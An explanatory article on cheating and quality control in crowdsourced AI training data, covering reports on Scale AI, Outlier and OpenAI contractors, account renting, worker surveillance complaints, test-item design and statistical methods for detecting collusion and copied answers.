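Requesters who want to replace crowdworkers with a model still need human labels to check whether the model is good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) presents a statistical test for this decision, which compares a model's labels with those of human annotators. If the annotators had secretly used a similar model, the test would overstate how closely the model's labels match human judgment.

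## Reports from firms that supply AI training data

The studies of language-model use cover surveys and short writing tasks. AI developers buy much of their training data from companies such as Scale AI and Mercor, which recruit contractors and sell their work. Outside researchers can't easily sample this work, so the public evidence about cheating at these companies comes from leaked documents, contractors who spoke to reporters, and reporters who posed as people looking to buy accounts or rent out their own.

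### Scale AI's work for Google

Besides Outlier, Scale AI runs an older labelling platform called Remotasks. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors flooded its Bulba Experts programme for Google, which was supposed to employ experts in various fields, with bad work, according to internal documents that the business magazine Inc. obtained. The documents describe this "spam" as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes", according to Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*.

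That description covers honest mistakes as well as cheating. It includes passing off a chatbot's reasoning as one's own, which deceives the requester, but also submitting incorrect information, which a worker may do only because they don't know the subject. A former queue manager, who reviewed contractors' work at Remotasks, told Inc. that clients required certain degrees but nobody verified them. If Scale AI assigned a chemistry question to a contractor with no chemistry training, a wrong answer would count as spam under this description, even if the contractor had tried hard.

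The same manager recalled that the team assigning contractors once "dumped 800 spammers" on the project, who then spammed every task. That figure is one person's recollection and relies on the same loose use of "spammer". Former contractors said that many spammers got paid because reviewers could not catch them all, and that some came back after Scale AI had removed them. Supervisors were advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a program that tries to detect chatbot text. Staff also had instructions, in memos and guidelines, to refuse or remove contractors from countries including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela.

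Scale AI told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The documents are compatible with this reply, since a company that writes memos about spam is also trying to remove it. It is unclear how much spam the safeguards missed. If 20% of submissions were spam and reviewers caught 95% of it, about 1% of the delivered work would still be spam. If they caught 70%, about 7% would be. Inc. did not claim to know how much spam got through. It wrote only that the episode "raises the question" of whether unqualified workers had muddied Google's data, in a passage quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025).

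Banning a whole country excludes honest contractors along with spammers. If one in five contractors there submits spam, the ban removes four honest people for every spammer. It also gives the excluded people, honest or not, a reason to work through an account registered in another country.

### Accounts for sale and for rent

Outlier pays different rates in different countries, so an account registered in Europe or North America is worth more than one registered in Kenya or India. This has led to a trade in accounts. AlgorithmWatch reporters investigated it using two false identities and found sellers on Facebook offering access to Outlier and similar services, including CrowdGen and Prolific.

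A reporter posing as "Bartolome", a resident of Spain, joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. A man with a Kenyan phone number asked to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name and claimed to get ten such accounts a day ready for work. The reporters broke off contact when Outlier's system asked for a photo ID. Another man offered to sell Bartolome an account for $70 and said it earned $35 an hour. Bartolome paid the $70 and then a further $30, refused a demand for another $50, and never received the account. The price alone was a reason for doubt, because two hours' work at the advertised rate would have covered it, and an owner who really had the account could have made far more by renting it out.

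The second identity, "Tudor" from Romania, advertised for someone to work on his Outlier account, offering them 40% of its earnings. Six of the people he spoke to were from Kenya, where Remotasks had shut down in March 2024. One called the offer "not bad" but said the Canadian owner of another account gave him 50%. Another, who specialised in mathematical problems, sent screenshots of work he said he had done through an Italian account. On an account paying $35 an hour, those shares would be $17.50 at 50% and $14 at 40%. Based on Koebler's report on pay in Nairobi, an hour on a rented account could earn a worker more than a day of ordinary labelling there.

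Workers who rent accounts may still produce good labels. The man with the Canadian account told Tudor that Outlier suspends accounts for poor work, which gives a renter who lives on a share of the earnings a strong reason to do the job well. A good mathematician can check a proof from any country. But the requester no longer knows who is answering, so a developer studying which responses Canadians prefer may be recording the preferences of someone who has never lived in Canada.

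A third Kenyan contact said he managed a team of workers and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, and he could not work out why. If he was telling the truth, one organiser had run dozens of accounts and Outlier's fraud detection had found them. But he gave no proof, he was looking for more accounts at the time, and AlgorithmWatch doubted his claim to be a Remotasks coordinator. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier had noticed many more bans and said the company was investigating groups that organise on Facebook.

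The reporters asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. Outlier did not answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification before getting any work, that it watches for signs of fraud as people work, and that it investigates suspicious accounts and closes them where necessary.

AlgorithmWatch concludes that account managers and workers "may belong to or be attached to criminal networks". Its evidence is that one seller took money and delivered nothing, and that one member of the WhatsApp group invited Bartolome to join a credit-card fraud. This does not establish the stronger claim in the article's opening summary, that criminal networks are taking over the management of these accounts. The article also describes families who share an account and friends who lend one for free, at least in other kinds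 of gig work.

Business Insider later found at least 100 Facebook groups that sold access to real and fake AI-training accounts, according to passages quoted in Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Facebook's owner, Meta, which had bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters alerted it. Internal documents showed that Scale AI had been fighting duplicate accounts for years and had barred people in some countries from projects to reduce cheating. The main AI-training companies forbid reselling accounts and told Business Insider that they have safeguards against it.

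The number of groups is a poor guide to the number of working accounts. One seller can advertise in many groups, and some of the accounts on offer do not exist, as Bartolome discovered, but the count also leaves out sales on WhatsApp and Telegram and private arrangements between relatives or friends. The count does show that the trade was open enough for reporters to find, whereas survey researchers had to infer duplicate accounts from shared addresses.

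### Contractors on OpenAI projects

By 2026, reviewers on some OpenAI projects were instructed not to use the kind of detectors that Scale AI's supervisors had been told to try. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors who work on OpenAI projects through other companies. Contractors on one of these projects read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate the responses and criticise them for faults such as flattering the user too much. According to one document, some projects have more than 10,000 contractors.

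All three contractors said that the rules forbid reviewers from using AI, and two said that people had lost their jobs for using it. One of them said that managers dismiss people for it "all the time" and that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted using AI and shared what they said was their termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. This contractor said they needed "a little boost" in a job that gave them no joy.

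The documents also contain guidance for reviewers, the contractors who check other contractors' work. Reviewers must not use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because detectors "are not reliable", and are told to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". They must not use AI themselves, even to translate or to correct their grammar.

A simple calculation supports that last instruction, provided the detector's errors are random. Suppose it wrongly flags 6% of human-written comments, the same rate as GPT-3.5 had on old survey answers. An honest contractor who submitted 20 comments would have a 71% chance of at least one false flag, but only about a 0.6% chance of five or more. Real errors are not random, though. A contractor whose ordinary style resembles a chatbot's would be wrongly flagged repeatedly, and a reviewer looking for an overall pattern would find one.

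The reviewers' judgement also has weaknesses. They look for repetitive wording, certain habits of punctuation and very fast work, but speed did not identify the suspected model users in Xu and Malkin's survey. Contractors post doubtful examples in Slack channels and ask colleagues whether AI wrote them. One contractor said the answer is usually yes. Nobody in those discussions knows who wrote the text, so their frequent agreement that AI did doesn't show they are right. Reviewers also have orders not to tell contractors why they suspect AI, because that would make AI use easier to hide, but this also makes it hard for an honest contractor to answer an accusation.

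Two of the contractors had worked for Mercor, which recruits specialists to review and improve AI output. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. In the statement Cox quotes, Mercor doesn't explain what counts as confirmation.

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, said they either chose a response at random without paying attention or deliberately picked the worst one, sometimes to harm the model's training. They doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating responses.

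Hidden test items should catch someone who always works this way. A person who picks at random almost never passes a test of 20 items, and a person who always picks the worse response would get nearly all of them wrong. If the account is accurate, perhaps these companies tested the work lightly, or the contractor recognised the tests or did this only occasionally. The contractor may also have exaggerated. Cox's article invites prompt reviewers at AI companies to get in touch, and people with a grievance are more likely to do so than contented ones.

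### From cases to rates

A contractor's "tons" could mean a hundred people or a thousand, which would be 1% or 10% of a project with 10,000 contractors. Even an exact count of dismissals would not give the rate of cheating, because it would include people dismissed by mistake and omit cheats whom reviewers missed. Suppose reviewers dismissed 200 people, of whom 150 had cheated. If reviewers catch half of all cheats, the real total is 300, and if they catch one in ten, it is 1,500. None of the companies in these reports has published the figures needed to choose between such estimates.

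Reports from different years are hard to compare for the same reason. Scale AI's documents cover 2023 and early 2024, when ChatGPT was new, while Cox's contractors describe 2026. Dismissals could rise because more workers cheat or because firms get better at detecting it, and the stricter bans that the student in Germany noticed might coincide with less cheating than before.

The reports also do not show whether bad labels affected a trained model. A bad label can affect a model only if it gets past the data company's reviewers and any checks by the client, and the client then uses it in training. A company may pay for work that it later throws away, so payment does not prove that a label passed the company's review. Landymore suggests that spam might explain the poor quality of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, but offers no evidence connecting the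 two. To establish such a connection, an outsider would need the delivered data, a record of which model used it, and preferably a second model trained without the suspect labels.

Reports of this kind are much stronger evidence that a practice exists. The documents about the Google project came from inside Scale AI, which had no obvious reason to invent memos about its own spam. The buyers and sellers who approached AlgorithmWatch's reporters did not know they were talking to reporters, so they had no reason to invent a story for the press, though some had reason to lie to a customer.

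### Mistaken bans

In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI had run projects for Google, Meta and xAI through Google Docs files that anyone with the link could open. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, the reporters reviewed 85 documents with thousands of pages. One file listed nearly 1,000 people whom Scale AI had "mistakenly banned", and others named workers it suspected of cheating.

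The list is rare evidence from a company's own records that honest workers get banned, but it doesn't show how often. Its 1,000 mistaken bans would be 10% of the total if Scale AI had banned 10,000 people, but 1% if it had banned 100,000. The true number of mistakes was probably higher, because the list could include only those that someone at the company had noticed. The exposure of the files did further harm, since strangers could have read accusations of cheating against workers who were wrongly suspected.

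Workers often can't tell whether such a mistake has affected them. A Business Insider report carried by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre (BHRRC) also described a contractor who trained AI for Uber and lost the job about a week after starting. The dismissal email gave no reason. The dismissal may have had nothing to do with cheating, but without a reason the contractor could neither contest an accusation nor rule one out. Suspended workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey may have faced the same uncertainty.

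### Identity checks and the privacy complaints

Companies' measures against account renting also affect workers who have never rented an account. On 27 October 2026, the Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, each on behalf of one Outlier freelance worker. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) reports that Outlier has more than 900,000 freelance workers. Two complaints went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) explains that no single national regulator takes the lead because Scale AI has no main office in the EU. The four authorities could therefore reach different conclusions.

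The complaints allege that Outlier lets outside companies, including TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, track people while they work. They also object to repeated identity checks by the verification company Persona, which involve images of government ID and video of the worker's face. Four of the workers say they asked for copies of their personal data and got no answer.

According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), a Dutch worker's record of network traffic from 22 May 2026 showed connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and several analytics companies. The French complaint alleges that one of those companies, Fullstory, logged cursor movements and typing. Researchers working on the case counted up to 19 trackers and said someone could replay a work session from the records.

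Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" the next day. It told Reuters that it discloses its practices and that they require contributors' consent. It said it uses these tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people accurately. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

Fraud prevention justifies some of these practices better than others. Repeated face checks respond directly to the trade that AlgorithmWatch described, because a later check may reveal that an account's owner has handed it to someone else. Typing records can help identify pasted chatbot text, as they did in the survey research. Sending data to an advertising network seems much less likely to expose a cheat. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Outlier's privacy policy allows Scale AI to share personal information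 with social-media and advertising networks for marketing. The policy also lets the company keep identity-check data for up to two years after a worker's last contact with it.

On some projects, Outlier also records the worker's screen with a separate tool. According to Popular AI's summary of the company's notice of 19 August 2026, the tool takes a screenshot about once a minute and sometimes records video. The screenshots can include private messages or other browser tabs. Scale AI deletes ordinary screenshots after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and it may keep video for 90 days. It says the tool does not record sound, webcam video or keystrokes beyond what appears on the screen. An automatic detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, and in severe cases a single screenshot may be enough.

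Such frequent monitoring needs an extremely low error rate. A person who works 30 monitored hours a week produces about 1,800 pictures. If the software flagged one innocent picture in 100,000, at random, about 1.8% of honest workers would receive a false flag each week, and about 59% would receive at least one in a year of 50 such weeks. Human reviewers could prevent most of these flags from leading to suspensions, but only if they look at the surrounding evidence as well as the flagged picture.

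Scale AI's public reply emphasises consent, but its own notice gives the company's "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for screen monitoring, not consent as the GDPR defines it. Relying on legitimate interests requires weighing a business's needs against the rights of the people it monitors. Workers can refuse the monitoring, but they then cannot start or continue paid sessions on projects that require it. Scale AI says they can stay on Outlier and take unmonitored projects. The value of that choice depends on whether such projects are available, and many data workers already spend hours each week waiting for tasks.

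## Trials of better test items and of replacing them

Requesters can also improve the test items, which intrudes on workers far less than recording their screens. A good test item looks like the ordinary work around it, and a careful worker will get it right. These aims can conflict when the work is hard. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) gives the example of telling similar bird breeds apart in photographs. Motivated workers misidentify many of the birds, so a hard test item is a poor measure of effort, but workers may easily spot an item simple enough for everybody to get right.

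Honest workers can also fail a test item because the requester's answer is wrong. Appen's *How to* guide on monitoring test items gives two examples. In one, the requester had marked a tweet's mood as neutral, but every worker correctly called it negative. In the other, every worker counted 11 likes on a tweet that had probably gained some since the requester wrote the answer.

One such mistake can make a careful worker much more likely to fail a short test. A careful worker who gets 10% of two-option items wrong has about a 7% chance of failing a ten-item test with a pass mark of 8. That chance rises to about 21% if the requester has the wrong answer to one item, and to about 50% if the requester has the wrong answer to two.

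### The mix of answers

*Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) tested whether the answers to test items influence how people label other items. Three of the four researchers worked for CrowdFlower, which sold this kind of quality control. Workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether products fitted searches on a shopping site. For the search "iPhone", a phone was "Matching" and a phone case was "Not Matching". Two rarer labels covered spam and unrelated results. In the ordinary work, 82.67% of results were Not Matching.

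Each worker had to pass a quiz of 20 test items, then got five more for every 20 results. After a mistake, the worker saw an explanation of the right answer. The researchers ran five versions of the job at once, which differed only in the mix of correct answers among the test items.

| Test items with the answer "Not Matching" | Workers who passed the quiz | Average accuracy of individual workers |
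|---|---|---|
| 8% | 19 | 69.0% |
| 23.3% | 18 | 70.8% |
| 47.3% | 25 | 74.9% |
| 56% | 37 | 76.3% |
| 84% | 17 | 79.0% |

Individual workers did best when the test items had nearly the same mix of answers as the real work. Le and colleagues explain that honest workers form an expectation of how common each answer is and apply it to later items. But someone who answered "Not Matching" every time would have been right on 82.67% of the ordinary results, more than the average worker in any group. They would also have scored about 84% on the test items in the last version, compared with about 47% in the version with the most even mix.

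Majority votes were most accurate with the even mix, at 87.67%, compared with 85% for the mix that mirrored the real work. This difference could be due to chance. Of the 255 people who opened the job, 116 passed the quiz, and the two versions relied on only 25 and 17 of them. The researchers had set unusually high pay, partly to attract dishonest workers, so the results may not apply to an ordinary job.

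Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends roughly equal numbers of each answer, and so does Toloka, to discourage guessing. Neither cites a trial. Balanced answers also make test items slightly easier to recognise when most of the real work has the same answer. In the balanced version, 20 ordinary results contained about 2.9 that matched, and five test items contained about 2.3, so about 44% of matching results were test items, compared with about 13% of non-matching ones. When the test items mirrored the real work, both figures were close to 20%. This difference is little help to workers who skip the reading, because they have to judge a result before knowing whether it matches.

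### Making test items from known mistakes

Le and colleagues used new test items because they knew that returning workers could learn the old ones. Writing enough new items by hand is expensive, and several of the same CrowdFlower staff soon proposed a cheaper way. In *Programmatic Gold* (2011), Oleson, Sorokin and colleagues describe software that inserts known errors into items whose correct answers are already established.

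Staff first check existing labels to find out which mistakes workers make. They then choose a change to the data that would produce an item of the kind workers get wrong, and software applies it to many correct items. For example, if workers on a job like the shopping one often accepted phone cases as phones, the software could take searches with a confirmed match and replace each phone with a case. The answer to every altered item would be "Not Matching", so no expert would need to label it. With 500 confirmed matches, this one mistake would yield 500 test items. Workers who got one wrong would see an explanation of the mistake.

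Oleson and colleagues report less manual work and better results overall. According to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, their study indicates that requesters can include more test items per ordinary item and get high-quality data without spending more. A bigger pool of test items is harder to memorise, but the labels could also have improved because the explanations teach workers the rules. The improvement alone is therefore weak evidence that workers had stopped recognising test items.

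Altered items can also become recognisable. If real searches for phones seldom return cases, workers may learn that a case usually means a test. Staff also have to check that each change makes the item wrong, since a case is a correct result for a shopper who typed "iPhone case".

Requesters could use the same method for preference data by adding a factual error to one of two good responses, so that the unaltered one is better. But two responses that differ in only one sentence would look odd among ordinary pairs, so the requester would have to rewrite one of them without changing which is better.

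### How platforms limit and replace test items

Platforms differ most in what they do when a worker has seen every test item. Appen never shows a worker the same test item twice, and once the items run out it accepts no more of that worker's work on the job. Requesters can switch this limit off, according to Appen's guide to test items, but workers who continue then do so without any checks. iMerit, another labelling company, also gives each worker one attempt at each test item, though a manager can reset the attempt, according to iMerit's *Benchmarks*. Scale AI let requesters choose whether workers who had run out of test items would see old ones again, according to its older guide, *Navigate Quality Lab*.

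Showing each worker a test item only once does little to stop workers from sharing it with others. Appen recommends 50 to 100 test items per job because, it says, a larger pool lets the job finish sooner. If a job has 100 test items and uses ten in a quiz and one on each ten-item page, a worker can complete 810 ordinary items before the test items run out, so anyone who stays on a large job long enough will see the whole pool.

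The image-labelling company CVAT deliberately reuses test items. Its *Introducing Honeypots* describes a project with 10,000 medical images, 100 of which an expert has labelled. Showing each of those 100 images five to ten times raises the share of checked images from 1% to between 5 and 10% with no further expert time. The requester can exclude bad test images later but cannot add new ones after creating the task. Colluding workers can learn to recognise such a small, fixed pool, although the risk is lower with a few vetted employees than with an anonymous crowd.

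The position of test items also matters. On Labelbox, the first five items in the queue are always tests, and each later item has a 10% chance of being one, according to Labelbox's *Benchmark*. The first five catch workers who have misunderstood the instructions before those workers mislabel many items. The survey by Gadiraju and colleagues suggests that these early tests are less useful for measuring sustained effort.

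Scale AI let requesters retire old test items by setting a pass rate and a number of completions. In its example, the software retires every item that workers have completed more than 20 times with over 80% accuracy. This could remove items whose answers have leaked, because leaks raise the pass rate. But an item that honest workers get right 90% of the time also has about a 95% chance of meeting the rule at its 21st completion. The rule would therefore work much like a limit on how many times an item is shown, and the items that stayed longest would be the hard ones and those with wrong answer keys.

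Requesters can find test items with wrong answers by checking which ones workers miss and dispute. Appen sorts test items by the share of workers who contest them, and automatically pauses a job if too many people miss and contest its items, though it does not publish the threshold. Unlike Appen, iMerit does not change recorded scores after correcting an item, so an honest worker keeps the lower score unless a manager allows another attempt. A person still has to review disputed items, because workers who share answers could also agree to contest a correct item.

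New test items often come from finished work. Scale AI's *Improving General Quality* describes software that suggests test items after each batch, and the requester can accept, fix or reject each one. Toloka's *Improve data labeling quality with automated control tasks* describes software that picks suitable items for experienced workers to label. Labelbox can turn the winning answer from several workers into a test answer.

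Test answers based on agreement are cheap to produce, but they can be wrong when workers share a mistake. If 30% of workers collude on a wrong answer and everyone else is right, keeping only items on which three workers all agree cuts the share of wrong answers from about 22% to 7%. Requiring five workers to agree cuts it to about 1.4%. Any wrong answers that remain would penalise honest workers and reward the colluders. Choosing labellers who did well on earlier test items helps only if those items had not leaked.

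Unanimous items also tend to be easy. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) develops rules for when to stop collecting answers and uses them to create test items automatically. It also analyses work from a commercial platform and finds that good workers were significantly better than poor ones on harder items, with very little difference on easier items.

The platforms' guides give no evidence that any of these rules catches more careless workers or reduces answer sharing. They also differ on how many test items to use. In March 2023, Toloka advised making at least 1% of items tests, but a Toloka page from the previous month called 30% a good share. For 30,000 ordinary answers at 10 cents each, 1% would add about $30 to the bill and 30% about $1,290. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* reports a rule of thumb from earlier research that the number of test items for each worker should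 be the square root of the number of labels they provide. That comes to about 32 test items for 1,000 labels, or 3%. By that rule, a 30% share would suit someone who provides only about 11 labels.

### Choosing items with a reward model

Few of these rules help a requester find preference comparisons with a clear answer. In Liu and colleagues' theory, test items should have near-certain answers and look like the other items. They use a reward model to search for such items. For each pair of responses, the model estimates the probability that people would prefer the first. The further this estimate is from 50%, the more certain it is. The software ranks all the pairs by certainty and selects the top ones. Human experts can then remove any that seem doubtful.

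To check the method, the researchers compared a reward model's choices with the recorded preferences in six datasets. For the 10% of pairs where the model was most certain, it agreed with the recorded choice more than 90% of the time in most datasets. Two other reward models showed a similar pattern. The researchers call all six human preference datasets, but they also report that GPT-4 rated the responses in one, UltraFeedback, so high agreement there shows that the same pairs were clear to two AI systems.

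They used this method to pick the two test items for their safety comparison on Prolific. A reward model trained on the same dataset gave the preferred response in each pair a probability above 99.99%. Of the 90 participants, 45 saw these two pairs unaltered and 45 saw them with the added instruction. All participants knew that a bonus worth half the base pay depended on passing an attention check that looked similar to the other items.

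The researchers used accuracy on the other seven pairs as a stand-in for the quality of each person's work.

| Type of test item | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Openly instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the hidden items are better at identifying good workers. The result favours the hidden items, but the sample is too small to establish that they are better. With seven pairs, one answer is worth 14 points, so the 4-point difference between the two gaps is less than a third of an answer per person. If participants got each pair right 88% of the time, independently, chance alone would typically shift that difference by at least 5 points.

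The researchers also suggest that hidden items affect how carefully people work. To test that, they would need to compare the overall accuracy of the two groups of 45. The separate figures for people who passed and people who failed can't show whether it is true, because with hidden items those who passed did slightly better and those who failed did slightly worse.

The trial's measure of quality also has limits. An answer counted as correct if it matched the dataset's recorded preference, and the researchers used only pairs where a reward model gave that preference a probability above 90%. The experiment therefore measured performance on fairly clear cases, though some are still debatable, such as one where a user wants to shame a political opponent in a debate and both responses offer help. The trial doesn't show whether people who pass the test items also take more care over the close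 comparisons that make up much of preference work.

### Why certain items do not expose model use

If test items are chosen by a model's certainty, a worker could probably pass them by copying a chatbot's choices. Liu and colleagues did not test this. A chatbot probably also gets right the items on which a reward model is certain and correct, so a pass is poor evidence that a person made the judgement.

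A worker who copies a chatbot that gets 95% of the test items right is more likely to pass than a careful person who gets 90% right. If the chatbot agrees with careful people on only 70% of ordinary comparisons, the requester gets the chatbot's choice on every one, including the 30% where careful people would have chosen differently.

Items that are easy for a reward model will not always be easy for a chatbot, but the similar results from three reward models suggest that the clearest pairs are easy for many models. The altered items that Oleson and colleagues proposed have the same weakness, because they target mistakes that people make and a capable chatbot may avoid.

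Items with certain answers still catch people who click at random. They can also catch workers who use a chatbot only for writing and rush through the multiple-choice questions, as many of the suspected model users in the survey by Xu and Malkin seem to have done. This is compatible with the finding that easy items barely separate good workers from poor ones, if even the poor workers on that platform were reading the items. An easy comparison can show whether a worker read it, but it shows much less about how well they judge difficult ones.

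To detect workers who copy a model's answers, a requester would need comparisons that careful people agree on but the model gets wrong. The requester could look for these among the reward model's confident errors. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, if the reward model agrees with the recorded choice on 92% of the 1,000 pairs it is most certain about, 80 are left for experts to examine, which would take under three hours at two minutes each. Some will turn out to be mistakes by the original labellers. The rest could expose a worker who relies on a similar model, but a different chatbot might get them right, and the requester would have to recheck them whenever a new model came out.

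## Trials of detecting collusion and copied answers

A requester can look for copying without test items by checking whether some workers' answers match more often than independent work would explain. But good workers also agree often. Two people who each get 95% of two-option items right, working separately, give the same answer about 90% of the time, which is also the match rate for someone who copies a co-worker but changes one answer in ten.

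*Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (2021) states that collusion is impossible to detect without known answers. This is true if everybody gives the same answers, because a crowd of experts would then look identical to a crowd of copiers. In most jobs, though, people make mistakes or hold unusual opinions, and when workers share these, it is much better evidence of copying than when they share correct answers.

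When most workers answer an item correctly, a shared wrong answer is stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct one. If one worker copied another, their answers are certain to match. If they worked separately, the chance of a match on a given answer is the share of independent workers who give it. Suppose 90% of people get a four-option item right and the rest split evenly between the wrong answers. A shared correct answer is then 1.1 times as likely under copying as under independent work, and a shared wrong answer is 30 times as likely, so it takes about 32 shared correct answers to provide as much evidence as one shared error.

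A shared error is strong evidence of copying only if few honest workers make it. If 30% of honest workers confuse the same two bird breeds, two workers are only about three times as likely to share that mistake when one copies the other as when they work independently. Shared errors are also weaker evidence on two-option items than on four-option ones, because everyone who errs gives the same wrong answer. If workers are 90% accurate, a shared error on a two-option item is ten times as likely under copying.

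*Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks* (Song, Liu and Zhang, 2021) turns this reasoning into a statistical model. For each pair of workers, the model estimates the probability H that they collude on an item. It assumes that colluding workers always give the same label and that each worker otherwise errs at their own rate. Two workers who are each right on 90% of two-option items should agree on 82% of them without colluding. If they agree on 91%, the extra matches suggest that H is about one half.

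Honest pairs can also match this often by chance. Over 100 shared items, an honest pair with this accuracy gives at least 91 matching answers about 0.9% of the time. A job with 100 workers has 4,950 pairs, so if they all labelled the same 100 items, about 46 honest pairs would match that often. Song and his co-authors therefore add a penalty that keeps H at zero unless the evidence is strong. They prove that, under certain conditions, the chance of correctly identifying the colluding pairs approaches 100% as the data grow, but this doesn't guarantee correct results for a small job.

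### Estimating error rates from everyone's answers

Most methods for combining workers' labels assume that the workers answer independently. The best known, the Dawid–Skene method (1979), estimates each worker's error rates without known answers. It usually starts by treating the majority's answer to each item as correct. It then compares each worker's labels with those answers, recalculates the answers with more weight on workers who seem reliable, and repeats these steps until the results settle.

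The method estimates a separate error rate for each kind of item, so it can detect that a worker often accepts phone cases as phones but rarely rejects a real phone. It also gives more weight to accurate workers, so on a two-option item, one person who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are each right 60% of the time.

Dawid–Skene works well when workers are independent. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated workers who gave three, five or seven independent votes on each item. Dawid–Skene recovered the correct labels six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote when some workers were deliberately wrong, and 3.0 to 3.5 points more often when none were.

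Copied answers can make Dawid–Skene give too much weight to the wrong workers. *Sybil Defense in Crowdsourcing Platforms* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with eight questions and five accounts, three of which belong to one person. An honest worker answers six questions correctly, but only two of those answers match the majority. One of the duplicate accounts also answers six questions and gets only two right, but all six answers match the majority. If Dawid–Skene started from these majority answers, it would rate the duplicate account as excellent and the honest worker as poor, then give the duplicate still more weight in the next round.

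Workers who copy answers from the same chatbot cause the same problem, even if they don't know one another. Using different chatbots may not solve it. According to *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), language models overlap in their training data and design, so they tend to fail on the same items. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) cites a result that such shared errors can reverse which label a method should choose.

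### Ratings that are too similar

Researchers rarely know which real workers colluded, but *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing* (KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen, 2014) used a dataset in which 36 of the 123 people later admitted it. The dataset came from a large online retailer and contained ratings of 20 products on a scale from 1 to 10. The colluders worked in about six groups of two to eleven people. They wanted to be paid without doing the work and had no interest in promoting a product. Members of a group gave similar but not identical ratings.

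The detection method first subtracts each product's average rating, so that two workers don't seem similar just because they both like a popular product. It then measures how similar the remaining differences are, on a scale from −1 to 1, and flags every pair of workers above 0.85. Suppose four products have average ratings of 8, 5, 3 and 6. A worker who rates them 9, 3, 6 and 5 differs from the averages by +1, −2, +3 and −1. A copier who changes only the third rating, from 6 to 5, has a similarity of 0.98 with that worker. An honest worker who gives 7, 6, 3 and 8 has a similarity of −0.53.

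On the real data, the method caught about 95% of the known colluders, and 86% of the people it flagged were known colluders. These percentages imply that it also flagged about six other people, who may have been colluders who had not confessed or honest people with similar tastes.

The result is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried several methods and chose the one that did best on both these data and their simulations. Collusion was also unusually common in this sample, as the retailer knew of none in the rest of the same surveys. If all six people were honest, the method wrongly flagged about 7% of honest workers. In a crowd of 1,000 with only 30 colluders, it would flag about 68 honest workers and 28 colluders.

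The copied ratings distorted the results even though the colluders were not trying to influence them. The copying shifted the average rating by more than 5% for at least half of the products, and by almost 18% for one. KhudaBukhsh and his co-authors corrected this by counting each detected group as a single rater, which reduced the largest shift to under 3%.

More ratings per person make accidental similarity less likely. In simulations, the method's accuracy reached 99% once each person had rated at least 25 products. The researchers warn that it suits opinions better than tasks with correct answers, where it could flag workers for being right. Preference data include both opinions and items with correct answers.

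### Groups of duplicate accounts

Good workers also tend to agree with each other, so Yuan and colleagues combine comparisons between workers with a few test items. Their software measures how often two accounts agree and lowers the similarity score if they have few items in common. Two accounts that agree on the only item they share get a similarity of 0.13, while two that agree on nine out of ten get about 0.69. The software then groups similar accounts and scores each group as a whole on about ten test items. A group that does well is probably made up of good workers, while one that does badly is probably made up of duplicates.

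Scoring a group takes far fewer test items than scoring every worker separately. But the method finds duplicate accounts only if they give bad answers, so a group of three accounts run by one careful worker would pass.

Most of the tests used simulated duplicate accounts. In one simulation with two-option items, 60% of the accounts were duplicates, and they agreed with one another about 90% of the time. The software caught 83% of the duplicates, but 16% of the accounts it flagged were honest, which means it flagged roughly a quarter of all honest workers. Removing the flagged accounts raised the accuracy of the final labels from 51% to 85%. The software did better when items had more answer options and worse when duplicates were rare, because few duplicates then labelled the same items.

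The researchers also found a real attack on the platform ChinaCrowds, where one person controlled seven of the 12 accounts on a job with 300 two-option questions and five answers to each. After the first 300 answers, the software flagged seven of the ten accounts that had taken part. Six were duplicates that shared a bank account, and the seventh belonged to an honest worker. The software correctly classified the two accounts that joined later after each had answered six questions.

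The shared bank account is much stronger evidence than the matching answers, because honest strangers often agree but seldom receive their pay in the same account. A single successful case also gives little indication of how often the method would miss an attack or wrongly flag an honest worker. The first check included four honest workers and flagged one of them, but with so small a sample, the true rate of false flags could be far lower or higher than a quarter.

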